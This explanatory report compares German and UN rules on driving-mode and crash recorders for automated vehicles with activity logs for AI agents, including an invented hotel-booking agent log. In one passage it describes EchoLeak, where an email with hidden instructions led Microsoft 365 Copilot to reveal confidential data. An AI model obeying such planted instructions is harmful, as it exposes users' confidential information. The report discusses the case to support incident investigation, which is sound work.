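# Recorders for automated vehicles and incident logs for AI agents: what Germany's 2017 law requires and what carries over

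## What do vehicle recorders and AI agent logs record?

A vehicle recorder stores data about how a car moved or who was driving it, for investigators to read after a crash. An activity log is the nearest equivalent for an AI agent, a software system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as running code, sending messages or changing files. Both are meant to help establish who or what was in control when harm occurred.

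In a car without automation, the person at the wheel is in control. A car that can drive itself for part of a journey has two possible drivers, and since 2017 German law has required such cars to record when control passes between them. With AI agents, it can also be unclear who caused an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite an agent that had remote access to a user's machine and made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. Investigators need a chronological record to work out how the person who granted the access, the developer who trained the model and the agent that issued the commands each contributed.

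### When a car has two possible drivers

Engineers and regulators describe driving automation on a scale that the standards body SAE International launched in 2014. It runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (the car can drive anywhere without a person). Three situations matter more than the six levels for working out who controls the car. *User communication*, a guide from BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, calls them assisted, automated and autonomous.

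In assisted mode, which covers levels 1 and 2, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a person must watch both the road and the system the whole time. BASt's examples include Tesla Autopilot. Level 2 is common in new cars, according to heise online's *Driving automation*. According to SAE's own chart, which the education campaign PAVE (2026) distributes as a handout, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Under the UN rules for assistance systems, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, the system never replaces the driver, who remains responsible for control.

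In automated mode, roughly level 3, the system drives, and the driver may turn to other things but must stay available. When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it signals the driver to resume control (a takeover request) and must give the driver enough time to do so. Under German rules, the driver must also take over without a request if something is obviously wrong, according to *Autonomous driving* from Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport.

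In autonomous mode there is no driver, and everyone on board is a passenger. BASt's example is a bus service in Monheim, in western Germany. German law allows such vehicles at level 4, meaning they can operate without a driver only under certain conditions, and only in areas that an authority has approved. In everyday speech, people also use "autonomous" for vehicles with less automation, including cars that need constant supervision. BASt published its guide partly because this usage had made the term unclear.

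A record of who was in control is useful mainly for cars with an automated mode, because control can pass between the human and the car several times on one journey, even seconds before a crash. With driver assistance a human is always driving, and a driverless bus has no human driver. An automated car also has an in-between phase, after it has asked the driver to take over and before the driver has responded. *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles*, by Kreutner, Lauterwasser and Gwehenberger of the insurer Allianz, describes the problem this creates for an insurer. A driver may state that the collision happened after the car had taken over, and without data nobody can confirm or refute it. The driver has an obvious motive for saying so, as the manufacturer does for disputing it.

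### Event data recorders and driving-mode recorders

Two kinds of recorder bear on such a dispute, and they hold quite different things.

The older kind is the event data recorder (EDR), which stores a few seconds of physical data around a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road safety regulator, describes how it works. While the car is moving, the recorder holds the latest readings in a small temporary memory. It saves them permanently when a defined condition, the trigger, occurs. Usually the trigger is an impact hard enough to fire an airbag or change the car's speed sharply; Kreutner and colleagues give the US threshold as a change of about 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder has a small power reserve so that it can finish saving the data if the crash cuts off the car's battery.

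Every recorder covered by the US rule must store the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle and whether the brake was on. Some also store steering, engine speed or the action of the anti-lock brakes. The original US standard requires these data for the five seconds before the crash, at two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) sets a timetable for raising that to twenty seconds at ten readings a second, starting with a quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles from September 2028. US law does not require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but NHTSA estimates that 99.5 per cent of light vehicles of model year 2021 have one that meets the standard.

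The newer kind is the driving-mode recorder. Its official name is the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD. It keeps a long, sparse list of changes of control, each with a time and a place. Kreutner and colleagues list the entries:

- the driver or the car switches the automated system on;
- the system issues a takeover request;
- the driver takes over;
- the system begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safe state, for example by stopping;
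- the system reports an error.

In this basic form, the recorder adds an entry whenever one of these events happens, whether or not anything goes wrong afterwards. A crash does not itself trigger an entry.

Suppose an automated car runs into the back of a lorry on a motorway. The EDR might show that the car was travelling at 110 km/h and that the brakes came on one second before the impact, but the basic US data set does not identify who or what applied them. The driving-mode recorder might show a takeover request nine seconds before the impact and a takeover by the driver three seconds before it. It would not show how fast the car was going or whether anyone braked. An investigator needs both records to establish how the car moved and who was in control, and could easily blame the wrong party with only one.

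Some cases need only one of the two recorders. Kreutner and colleagues imagine a driver who receives a penalty notice for going 20 km/h over the limit while the automated system was driving. There was no crash, so an EDR would have saved nothing, but a driving-mode recorder could clear the driver. An EDR can also stay empty after a serious collision. Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues point out in *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles* (2020) that many crashes with pedestrians and cyclists do not trigger the recorder, because a person's body barely slows a car.

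People commonly use "black box" to mean the EDR, but *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of work for the British government, compares the driving-mode recorder to an aircraft's black box. Being told that a car had a "black box" therefore reveals very little about what an investigator will find in it. The term is even more confusing in discussions of AI, where it means a system whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect, which is nearly the opposite of a recorder.

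The phrase is partly justified because the two recorders' functions are converging. The UN working group that deals with both now recommends that a driving-mode recorder also save detailed data on the vehicle's motion and sensors when a trigger such as a collision occurs, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. In January 2022, UN delegates had already found their table comparing the two recorders out of date and in need of a complete revision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2022). What caused a crash and what status the driving system and driver were in remain separate questions, even where one device records the data for both. The group's mandate, quoted in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by one of its chairs, covers data for both purposes.

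### An AI agent at work, and its log

Ezell and colleagues define AI agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by interacting autonomously with the world. Many of today's agents have three parts. A language model reads and produces text. Tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment account, act on the world. Ordinary program code, which developers call scaffolding, passes text to the model, reads its output and operates the tools.

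In an invented example, a clerk at a small firm asks an agent to cancel the duplicate hotel booking for a colleague's trip to Leipzig. The scaffolding combines this instruction with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing directions, and sends both to the model. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the booking system itself. Instead, it produces a request, in a fixed format, to search the bookings for "Leipzig". The scaffolding recognises the format and runs the search. This is a tool call. The tool result, a list of two bookings, goes back to the model as more text. The model then uses all the text so far to produce its next output, a request to cancel one of the two bookings. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message for the clerk instead of another request.

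An activity log is the time-ordered record of these steps. In plain form, the log of the Leipzig task might look like this:

| Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Instruction | Cancel the duplicate hotel booking for the Leipzig trip |
| 09:14:05 | Model output | Request to search bookings for "Leipzig" |
| 09:14:05 | Tool call | Booking search, "Leipzig" |
| 09:14:06 | Tool result | No. 4471, 12–14 May, no refund; no. 4498, 12–14 May, free cancellation |
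| 09:14:09 | Model output | Request to cancel no. 4471 |
| 09:14:09 | Tool call | Cancellation of no. 4471 |
| 09:14:11 | Tool result | No. 4471 cancelled, €310 not refunded |
| 09:14:13 | Model output | Message to the clerk: duplicate cancelled |

The log proves that the firm lost €310 because the agent cancelled the non-refundable booking and kept the one it could have cancelled for free. It also shows that the model had the refund terms three seconds before the mistake, which rules out the possibility that the booking system never supplied them.

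Ezell and colleagues want to log much more than these eight lines. They define an activity log as covering all of the agent's inputs and outputs, and they recommend a separate record for each component so that an investigator can tell a fault in the model from a fault in the scaffolding. They would also record the system prompt, the exact model version, a session identifier, an anonymised user identifier, and the model's reasoning trace, which is the working that many models write out before they answer. A trace for the Leipzig task might contain a false assumption, such as that the lower booking number must be the duplicate. That would be a useful clue, but Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output.

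Even a full log can have gaps. Ezell and colleagues note that when an agent works through a browser, the log may consist of screen snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

It is also harder to tell who is in control of an AI agent than of a car. An automated car has a driver and a system, and most of the time one of them is driving. In the Leipzig case, the clerk gave a vague instruction, the developer wrote the system prompt and trained the model, and the firm chose to let the agent cancel bookings without asking. Outsiders can also influence an agent. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft has since fixed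 the flaw. A log entry stating that "the agent" was active would have been accurate but of little help, because an investigator would need the text of the email and the outputs that followed it.

### What a designer has to settle

The designer of a record for a car or an agent must decide what it will contain, how long it will be kept and who may read it. A bad choice on any one of these can make the record useless. A Leipzig log without the tool results would not show whether the model received the refund terms. If the deployer, the business that puts the agent to use, deleted its logs after a week, the evidence would be gone by the time the colleague arrived at the hotel in May. If only the developer could open the log, even a complete one, the firm would have to request evidence from a company with a stake in the answer. Kreutner and colleagues observed in 2019 that crash data from cars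 in the EU could likewise still be read mainly by the manufacturer.

Cars offer worked answers to all three, but agents differ from cars in ways that limit what can be borrowed. One difference is the volume of data. An EDR that records two readings a second for five seconds stores about ten values for each quantity, and even the new US standard raises this only to about two hundred. A driving-mode recorder may add only a few entries per journey. An agent's log has no natural size, since a single tool result can be an entire web page or a long document, and a demanding task can repeat the cycle of output and tool call hundreds of times. Its designer also cannot write a short list of possible entries in advance, because what an agent can do depends on the tools connected to it.

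The other difference is in how the decisions are made. Developers train a model on data and do not write out its behaviour rule by rule, so an investigator cannot trace the choice of booking 4471 to a line of code. The log records what went into the model and what came out. Automated cars share this difficulty to a degree. Böhm and colleagues argue that investigators must always be able to trace a driving system's decisions, and they connect this with research on explainable AI. But a driving-mode recorder can serve its main purpose without explaining those decisions. According to Chen and Hynd, a record that the system was in control at the time of an incident establishes in Great Britain that the manufacturer or another authorised company is liable, and the person on board is not. The injured party need not wait for engineers to find out why the system braked late. A record that the agent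 sent the Leipzig cancellation does not settle liability for the firm in this way, because the fault could still lie in the clerk's wording, the firm's permissions or the developer's model.

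## What does Germany's 2017 law require?

In Germany, the keeper of the car (*Halter*), the person or firm that runs it at its own expense, owes compensation whoever was driving. A record that the system was driving therefore mainly helps to establish whether the driver was at fault. In Great Britain, by contrast, such a record can settle who is liable.

An Act of 16 June 2017 introduced the duty to record by amending the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), a 1909 statute that covers the admission of vehicles to the road, traffic offences and liability for accidents. The 2017 Act added sections 1a and 1b, on automated driving and the driver's duties, and sections 63a and 63b, on data. The official text, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz as *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), includes amendments up to 12 May 2026.

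### A driver who may look away

Section 1a allows drivers to use an automated driving function on public roads if they use it as intended. For example, a driver may not switch on a motorway system on a country road, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

Once activated, the function must be able to steer the car, control its speed and obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. It must recognise when the driver needs to take over and issue a takeover request with enough time to spare. The driver must be able to override it or switch it off at any moment, and it must alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's description of the system. In that description, the manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these conditions. The function must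 also comply with international technical rules that apply in Germany, or have special EU approval.

Section 1b allows the driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls in automated mode, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request. The driver must also take over without delay when they notice, or should notice "because of obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer exist.

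The duty to take over without a request is much harder to define, because what counts as an obvious circumstance depends on how closely drivers must watch the road. The Bundesrat, the chamber where the state governments vote on legislation, made this point in its opinion on the bill, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017). If drivers had to watch the road the whole time, a speed limit sign that the car had missed would be an obvious circumstance. If they had to watch only some of the time, sudden snowfall would be one. If they could turn away completely, perhaps only every warning light in the car flashing at once would count.

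The bill did not specify how attentive the driver had to be. The government partly accepted the criticism and said it would consider a clarification, possibly as a new first paragraph of section 1b. The Act has such a paragraph, which permits the driver to turn away and sets the condition for doing so, but it still does not specify how often a driver who is answering emails must look up.

The permission applies only to cars that meet the conditions of section 1a, a limit that was easy to misunderstand. In a survey for the consumer federation vzbv, 27 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that drivers could already turn away from the traffic with an "autopilot" switched on (vzbv, *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen*, 2016). The government gave this kind of confusion as a reason to legislate before any qualifying car was on sale. It argued that advertising for the partly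 automated systems then entering the market could mislead buyers about how attentive they still had to be.

### Why it matters who was driving

Under section 1a, a person who activates the function is still legally the driver, even while the system is steering. After a crash, the keeper and the driver may therefore each owe compensation under different rules, though they are often the same person.

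Section 7 makes the keeper strictly liable, so if the car's operation kills or injures someone or damages property, the keeper must pay even if no one was at fault. The main exception is force majeure, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that technical defects and errors by the automation do not normally qualify. The victim can also claim directly from the car's liability insurer. Most victims can therefore get compensation without finding out who was driving.

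Section 18 makes the driver liable as well, but only for fault. The law presumes fault unless the driver proves that they took proper care. With an automated car, that proof may depend on events that nobody outside the car could see.

In the earlier example, a car runs into the back of a lorry, and the driver says that the system was in control and gave no warning. If that is true, and nothing obvious was amiss, the driver was entitled to look away and was probably not at fault. If the system issued a takeover request nine seconds before the impact and the driver responded six seconds later, the driver may well have been at fault. If the driver had switched the system off a minute earlier, this was an ordinary rear-end collision. All three crashes could leave the same damage and skid marks, and the driver may be the only witness. Without a record, a driver who did nothing wrong may be unable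 to rebut the presumption of fault.

In criminal cases and proceedings over fines, a missing record can help the driver instead. The Bundesrat expected difficulties in proving a case when an accused driver blames a technical defect that nobody could have noticed. It also cited the bill's explanation, where the government wrote that the record was meant to stop drivers from making a blanket claim that the system had failed.

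The answer also matters to insurers and manufacturers. An insurer that has paid the victim may want to recover the money from the manufacturer, and to do so it needs evidence that the system was driving. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages call the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers one of the biggest open problems for the market.

A victim with a very large claim may also need to know whether an automated function was in use. Section 12 caps strict liability at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage, but doubles both caps if the use of an automated function caused the damage. The Bundesrat wanted to delete the higher caps, arguing that an injury is just as bad when a drunk driver causes it as when a faulty system does. The government kept them to protect victims.

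The record can prove that the driver in the lorry case took six seconds to respond, but a court would still have to decide from the circumstances whether that was too long, because the Act sets no time limit. The Bundesrat found the bill's wording too soft and proposed a minimum based on human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin. The government replied that "without delay" was an established legal term meaning without culpable hesitation, and that international rules would set minimum warning times.

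### Section 63a, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph requires the car to store its position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system issues a takeover request, or a technical fault occurs in the system.

The times show whether the driver or the system was driving when the crash happened, and how long the driver took to respond to a request. They come from satellites, so a wrongly set dashboard clock does not affect them. The position can show whether the driver was using the function where the manufacturer permits it, for instance only on motorways. If a driver blames the system, a fault entry can support that claim and the lack of one can count against it.

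The second paragraph allows the authorities that punish traffic offences to obtain the data on request, store them and use them. Which authorities these are depends on the state. They may obtain only as much data as they need to establish the facts listed in the first paragraph in the case at hand, and general data protection law still applies. The government gave two roadside checks as examples of this limit. An officer who inspects a driver's papers needs none of the data. If a driver stopped for speeding says the system was driving, the authority needs the data for exactly that moment.

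The third paragraph covers legal claims. If the automated car was involved in an accident covered by section 7, the keeper must arrange for the data to reach any third party who needs them to assert, satisfy or defend against a resulting claim. The third party could be an injured cyclist, the owner of the lorry or an insurer. The same limit on quantity applies. Because the duty is to arrange the release, it applies even if the keeper does not hold the data.

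The fourth paragraph requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was involved in an accident covered by section 7. The longer period applies even if nobody reports the accident or makes a claim. This could cause difficulty if, for example, a car brushes a cyclist and neither the driver nor the car detects it, because whoever manages the data would have no reason to keep them beyond six months.

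The fifth paragraph allows the transfer of anonymised data to third parties for accident research. It covers only data connected with an accident under section 7. Researchers can therefore study handovers that preceded crashes, but they get no access to the much larger number that went well, which they would need for comparison.

### What the section leaves out

The required record is very small. It contains no speed, braking or sensor data, so it cannot show what the car detected or why it made a particular manoeuvre. It also omits the reason for a takeover request, and the section does not list the minimal-risk manoeuvre as an event to record.

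The government left out most of this deliberately. It told the Bundesrat that the section covered exactly the data needed to establish who was driving and whether there had been a takeover request or a fault. It said that data on driving style or speed would not be collected, and that the bill was not meant to introduce general data recording to investigate accidents. Yet the same reply said that reading out the data was necessary after accidents. These statements are compatible if the record is meant to show who was driving and other evidence has to show how the crash happened. In 2021, parliament required much more data to be recorded for driverless vehicles, including speed and acceleration, under section 1g.

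Section 63a also does not specify who must store the data or where. Its first paragraph provides that "vehicles" store the data, but a vehicle cannot bear a legal duty. The Bundesrat asked whether the duty fell on the driver, the keeper, the manufacturer or the dealer, and whether the data would be kept in a box in the car or on a server belonging to the manufacturer or dealer. If the data are on a manufacturer's server, a keeper who has to arrange their release under the third paragraph depends on the manufacturer's cooperation, which section 63a does not expressly require.

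Section 63b gives the federal transport ministry the power to settle some of these points by ordinance, after consulting the federal data protection commissioner and informing the Bundestag, the elected federal parliament. An ordinance may specify:

- the technical design and location of the storage medium, and the way in which the data are stored;
- who has the duty to store them;
- how to protect them from unauthorised access when the car is sold.

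The ministry may issue such an ordinance but does not have to. The government said in 2019 that there was none, and there has been no sign of one since. A May 2026 overview of the main legislation by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages includes an ordinance on driverless vehicles from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (2022) and a 2025 ordinance on remote driving, but nothing under section 63b. In 2017 the government expected international rules to set the recorder's basic requirements and a German ordinance to add the details. The international rules came in UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021.

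### The dispute over the bill

The government drafted the law in a hurry. On 21 December 2016, the transport ministry asked interested organisations to comment on its draft by 5 January 2017. The German Road Safety Council (DVR) complained in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf* (2017) that the holidays left no time to consult its members properly. The Bundesrat adopted its opinion on the bill on 10 March. According to Gen Re, a reinsurance company, the Bundestag passed the bill on 30 March and the Bundesrat gave its consent on 12 May.

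The Bundesrat had called for a fundamental revision of the bill and a comprehensive reworking of section 63a. It did not get everything it asked for, but the rules on data changed considerably between the bill and the Act:

| | Government bill | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Who was driving; takeover requests; faults | Position and satellite time at each change of control, takeover request and fault |
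| Authorities | Those that monitor traffic had a right to the data | Those that punish traffic offences may receive the data |
| People with claims | Had to show a credible need; nobody named as responsible for the release | Must need the data for a claim; the keeper must arrange the release |
| Deletion | After three years at the latest | After six months, or three years after an accident |

The change to the deletion rule closed a gap in the bill, which set a maximum period for keeping the record but no minimum. The Bundesrat pointed out that a keeper or driver could therefore have deleted the record straight after the journey, defeating its purpose. The government agreed and proposed removing the words "at the latest", which made the maximum period a fixed one, and said it was considering a fine for anyone who deleted or altered the data early. The Bundesrat also objected that three years,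 although it matched the limitation period for civil claims, was too short for prosecuting the most serious offences, such as negligent homicide, but the Act did not extend the period.

The Bundesrat called for data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, and stressed that any data that could be linked to a number plate were personal. But it also wanted the record to include an exact time, the car's location and the reason for each takeover request. The government rejected these additions, citing data minimisation. The Bundestag still included the time and location in the Act, but not the reason.

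The Bundesrat had a good argument for recording why a system asked the driver to take over. The reason might be that dirt had made a speed limit sign unreadable, or that a collision was imminent. A six-second delay could be excusable in the first case and disastrous in the second, but the record required by section 63a looks the same in both. A court would need other evidence of how urgent the situation was and whether the driver could have known.

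The Bundesrat also wanted drivers and keepers to consent before anyone collected their data or passed it on, and to be able to withdraw that consent. The government replied that consent was irrelevant where someone had an enforceable claim to the data. The record could hardly work as evidence otherwise, since a driver at fault could withhold it. The Bundesrat was also concerned that a new driver of a rental car or a new owner of a used car might be able to read a previous one's journeys. The government refused to shorten the retention period for these cars because their data might also be needed as evidence. Data protection on resale became one of the subjects that an ordinance under section 63b could cover.

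The Bundesrat's broader objection was that the bill placed too much of the risk on consumers. It cited a vzbv survey from April 2016 in which 63 per cent of consumers were worried about liability and data protection in driverless cars. It regretted that the bill contained no special liability for manufacturers and proposed extending strict liability to them in proportion to the degree of automation. It argued that consumers would struggle to prove which technical fault had caused an accident. The government considered existing product liability law sufficient. It added that treating the user of the system as the driver did not mean that the driver was always liable and the manufacturer never.

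Section 63a does little to help consumers prove that a vehicle was defective. The record can help a driver show that the system was in control, but a product liability claim against the manufacturer requires evidence of a defect. An entry for a technical fault may help, but if the system misjudged the traffic without reporting a fault, the record contains nothing about the error.

### Evaluation and new wording

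The 2017 Act required the government to evaluate the new rules after the end of 2019. The Bundesrat had specifically asked that the evaluation cover the provisions on data. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021) had no German experience to evaluate, because no car with a function covered by section 1a had been registered in Germany and the government knew of no application for approval. The government had also stated in an answer to the Deutscher Bundestag that no model to which section 1a would apply had been approved. One likely reason was that UN Regulation 157, the first set of international rules for such a function, had only just come into force.

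The evaluation reports that a UN group was developing rules for data recording and for a driving-mode recorder. Japan's amended traffic law, in force from April 2020, already included requirements to store operating data. Because there were no automated cars on German roads, the evaluation could not test whether six months was long enough to store the data, whether vehicle keepers could obtain it or whether the entries settled disputes.

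Mercedes-Benz and BMW later obtained approval for level 3 systems in production cars, but both announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Neither level 3 nor level 4 systems have reached German roads in significant numbers, so the detailed rules in Section 63a have had little practical use.

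In the most recent change to the law, the Fifth Amending Act of May 2026 replaced the 2017 Act's phrase "highly or fully automated" (*hoch- oder vollautomatisiert*) driving functions with "automated" driving functions throughout these sections. The earlier terms came from an older German scale on which "highly automated" meant level 3. On the international SAE scale, level 3 is "conditional" automation and level 4 is "high" automation, so "highly automated" could describe either a car that needs a driver on standby or one that does not. The government said it wanted to follow international usage and distinguish these functions more clearly from autonomous driving.

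The amendment changed only the name of the system in section 63a and kept the same events to be recorded, recipients and deletion periods. The replacement left a grammatical error in the first paragraph, where the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz now reads "dem automatisierter System" instead of "dem automatisierten System".

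## How did technical rules turn the duty into a recorder?

Section 63a lists the moments a car must record but leaves out details an engineer needs to build the recorder, such as how accurate the clock must be, how many entries the memory must hold and what kind of crash it must survive. Most of these details came from a forum in Geneva, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree technical rules for vehicles. Many countries recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 treaty, so a carmaker that gets a model approved in one of them can sell it in the others without further checks.

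### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers only automated lane keeping systems. These steer and control speed for long stretches on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version limited the systems to 60 km/h, so in practice they could be used only in motorway traffic jams. In 2022 UN delegates raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Their negotiations, documented by GlobalAutoRegs, also covered which lane-change data the recorder should keep.

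Every car with such a system must have a driving-mode recorder. The driver cannot switch the system on unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during the journey, the system must issue a takeover request.

The amended text from UNECE lists sixteen kinds of event. The recorder must add an entry when:

- the driver switches the system on;
- the system goes off, because the driver used the switch or overrode the steering, accelerator or brake;
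- the system issues a takeover request;
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends (two kinds);
- the EDR's trigger occurs;
- the car detects a collision;
- a minimal-risk manoeuvre begins;
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure (two kinds);
- a lane change starts, ends or is broken off (three kinds);
- the car starts or ends a deliberate crossing of a lane marking (two kinds).

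Most lane changes are harmless, and recording them all would fill the memory. The recorder therefore has to keep the start and end of a lane change only if a more serious event, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, follows within 30 seconds.

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason for it where the regulation lists one, the date, and the time in hours, minutes and seconds. The time must be accurate to within one second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running. For the lorry crash in the earlier sections, the record might look like this:

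| Time (UTC) | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 07:41:10 | System on | – |
| 08:02:31 | Takeover request | Unplanned event |
| 08:02:37 | System off | Driver overrode the steering |
| 08:02:40 | EDR trigger | – |

The third column gives the reason for the takeover request, which section 63a leaves out. The UN recorder distinguishes eight reasons, including a planned event such as an approaching motorway exit, an unplanned event, a system failure, and a driver who has left the seat or unbuckled. The categories are coarse, since a missing lane marking and a load falling off a lorry would both be unplanned events. An investigator may still be able to tell the two apart if the car braked hard for the load, because any braking harder than 5 m/s², roughly half of what a car can manage on a dry road, counts as an emergency manoeuvre and is recorded separately.

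Regulation 157 also sets the kind of warning time the German government had expected from international rules. The system must intensify its warning no later than four seconds after a takeover request begins. If the driver still does not respond, it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The driver in the example took over after six seconds, before the car would have begun to stop by itself. A court could compare the six seconds with these limits, although they do not settle whether the driver acted "without delay" under German law. The six-second figure is also approximate. If the times of the request and the takeover may each be wrong by a second, the true interval could be anything from four to eight seconds.

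The regulation also requires that anyone who reads the EDR through the car's standard diagnostic socket be able to retrieve the driving-mode entries from the 30 seconds before the trigger. If there are none, they must at least be able to retrieve the last entry for the system turning on or off since the driver started the car. Where national law requires anonymity, the read-out gives the number of seconds between each event and the trigger instead of the date and time.

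### The missing position

UN Regulation 157 does not require the recorder to store the car's position, although section 63a requires a position for every entry. The regulation also does not require the time to come from satellites. A car can therefore get UN approval with a recorder that falls short of German law.

A manufacturer can satisfy both section 63a and UN Regulation 157 by adding a position field, because the regulation's list of data is only a minimum. It is less clear that Germany could force a manufacturer to add one. Regulation 157 leaves data access, privacy and data protection to national law, but it has no similar clause for additional fields, and section 63a does not specify who must store the data. An ordinance under section 63b could have addressed the mismatch.

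Without the vehicle's position, the record cannot show whether the driver was using the system on a suitable road. Regulation 157 is meant to prevent such misuse by requiring that the system activate only on suitable roads. But if the software mistook a country road for a motorway, the entries would look the same as on any other journey.

### Memory, crashes and tampering

On storage capacity, Regulation 157 requires only that the manufacturer document it and does not set a size. The figure of 2,500 timestamps comes from a footnote. According to that footnote, the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) was considering 2,500 as the equivalent of six months of use, based on a study by one of the member countries. The footnote was in the 2021 text and remains in the amended one.

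A limit of 2,500 entries over six months allows about fourteen a day. A stretch of automated driving without incident needs two entries, or three if it ends with a takeover request, so the memory would be enough for someone who uses the system four or five times a day. Someone who drives for a living could fill it sooner.

Once the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The regulation requires this to respect the legal requirements on availability but doesn't explain how. The roughly six months that the memory covers happens to match the ordinary period in section 63a. The three-year period that applies after an accident is harder to meet, because Regulation 157 has no rule for locking the entries that relate to a crash. If the owner repairs the car and keeps using it, new journeys could erase those entries within about six months, unless someone copies them in time or the manufacturer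 programs an exception.

The requirements for protection against physical damage are much more specific. In cars and vans, the data must remain retrievable after impacts as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests, and if the main power supply is lost. The manufacturer must provide instructions for reading the data. The regulation also requires access through the diagnostic socket, which partly settles the Bundesrat's question about whether the data would be in the car or on a server.

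The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation", such as the erasure of data, and mentions anti-tampering design as a way to provide it. It does not require a digital signature or a second copy outside the car. The manufacturer has to convince the testing body that the protection is adequate, and the approval form has a yes-or-no box for it. This may well stop a driver from deleting an awkward entry, but it gives less assurance against tampering by the manufacturer, which designed the protection and may be a party to the dispute.

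### What Regulation 160 adds

The EDR has its own rules in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which do require crash data to be locked. Once an airbag or belt tensioner has fired, later events must not overwrite the record. The memory must be able to hold at least three events, and it must be impossible to switch the recorder off.

Three events trigger a recording in this text: a change in forward or sideways speed above the US threshold; the firing of an airbag or similar restraint; and the activation of a device that protects people outside the car, such as a bonnet that pops up when it hits a pedestrian. The third trigger captures some collisions with pedestrians and cyclists that the other two would miss, but only in cars that have such a device.

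The recorder saves five seconds of data before the crash at two readings a second, as the original US standard requires. The list of mandatory data is longer than the basic US list and includes steering, acceleration and the status of assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. The brake entry refers to the pedal, so if the car brakes by itself, the entry might stay "off" while the acceleration readings show the car slowing down. An investigator who saw only the brake entry could conclude that the car hadn't braked.

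Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle's identification number, its position, information about the driver, and the date and time. It also does not cover sound or video. An EDR file alone therefore does not show the day or road of the crash. Negotiators are working on a further revision, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and industry still disagreed in the summer of 2026 about how many readings per second the revision should require.

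### Section 1g: a record for vehicles without a driver

Since 2021, German law has allowed autonomous vehicles that have no driver but do have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle remotely. If the vehicle can continue only with an unusual manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, it can propose one for the supervisor to approve. After a crash, an investigator needs to know what the vehicle was doing and whether the supervisor intervened.

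Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act lists thirteen categories of data, which fall into four groups:

- **Identity and place:** the vehicle identification number and position data.
- **The driving function:** when and how often it was in use, went on or went off; when and how often the supervisor approved alternative manoeuvres; and system monitoring data, including the software version.
- **The vehicle:** speed, acceleration in both directions, lights, power supply, and the state of the safety systems and what activated them.
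- **Surroundings and connections:** weather and other environmental conditions, the quality of the data connection, and commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside.

Much of this goes beyond what an EDR or the recorder in Regulation 157 must store. For example, if a vehicle reacted too late to a supervisor's command, the connection data could show whether the network had delayed the command.

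The section also lists four occasions for storing the data: when the technical supervisor intervenes, when a conflict scenario occurs (in particular an accident or near-accident), when the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change or swerves, and when a fault disrupts its operation.

The Act does not define "conflict scenario" or "near-accident", and both terms are vague. An accident leaves damage or an injured person, but a near-accident may leave no trace except the data in question. If a cyclist wobbles towards a driverless bus and the bus brakes moderately, one operator might treat that as a near-accident and store the data, while another might treat it as ordinary city traffic and have no record if the cyclist later complained. An operator that stores too little breaches section 1g, but storing too much to be safe may conflict with data minimisation.

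Software has to recognise an occasion for recording as it happens, so somebody must turn the legal term into a number, such as a rate of braking or a distance. Regulation 157 does this for emergency manoeuvres with its figure of 5 m/s², but Section 1g contains no such figure. The Act leaves technical details to the AFGBV, the transport ministry's 2022 ordinance on driverless vehicles, which has its own provision on data storage.

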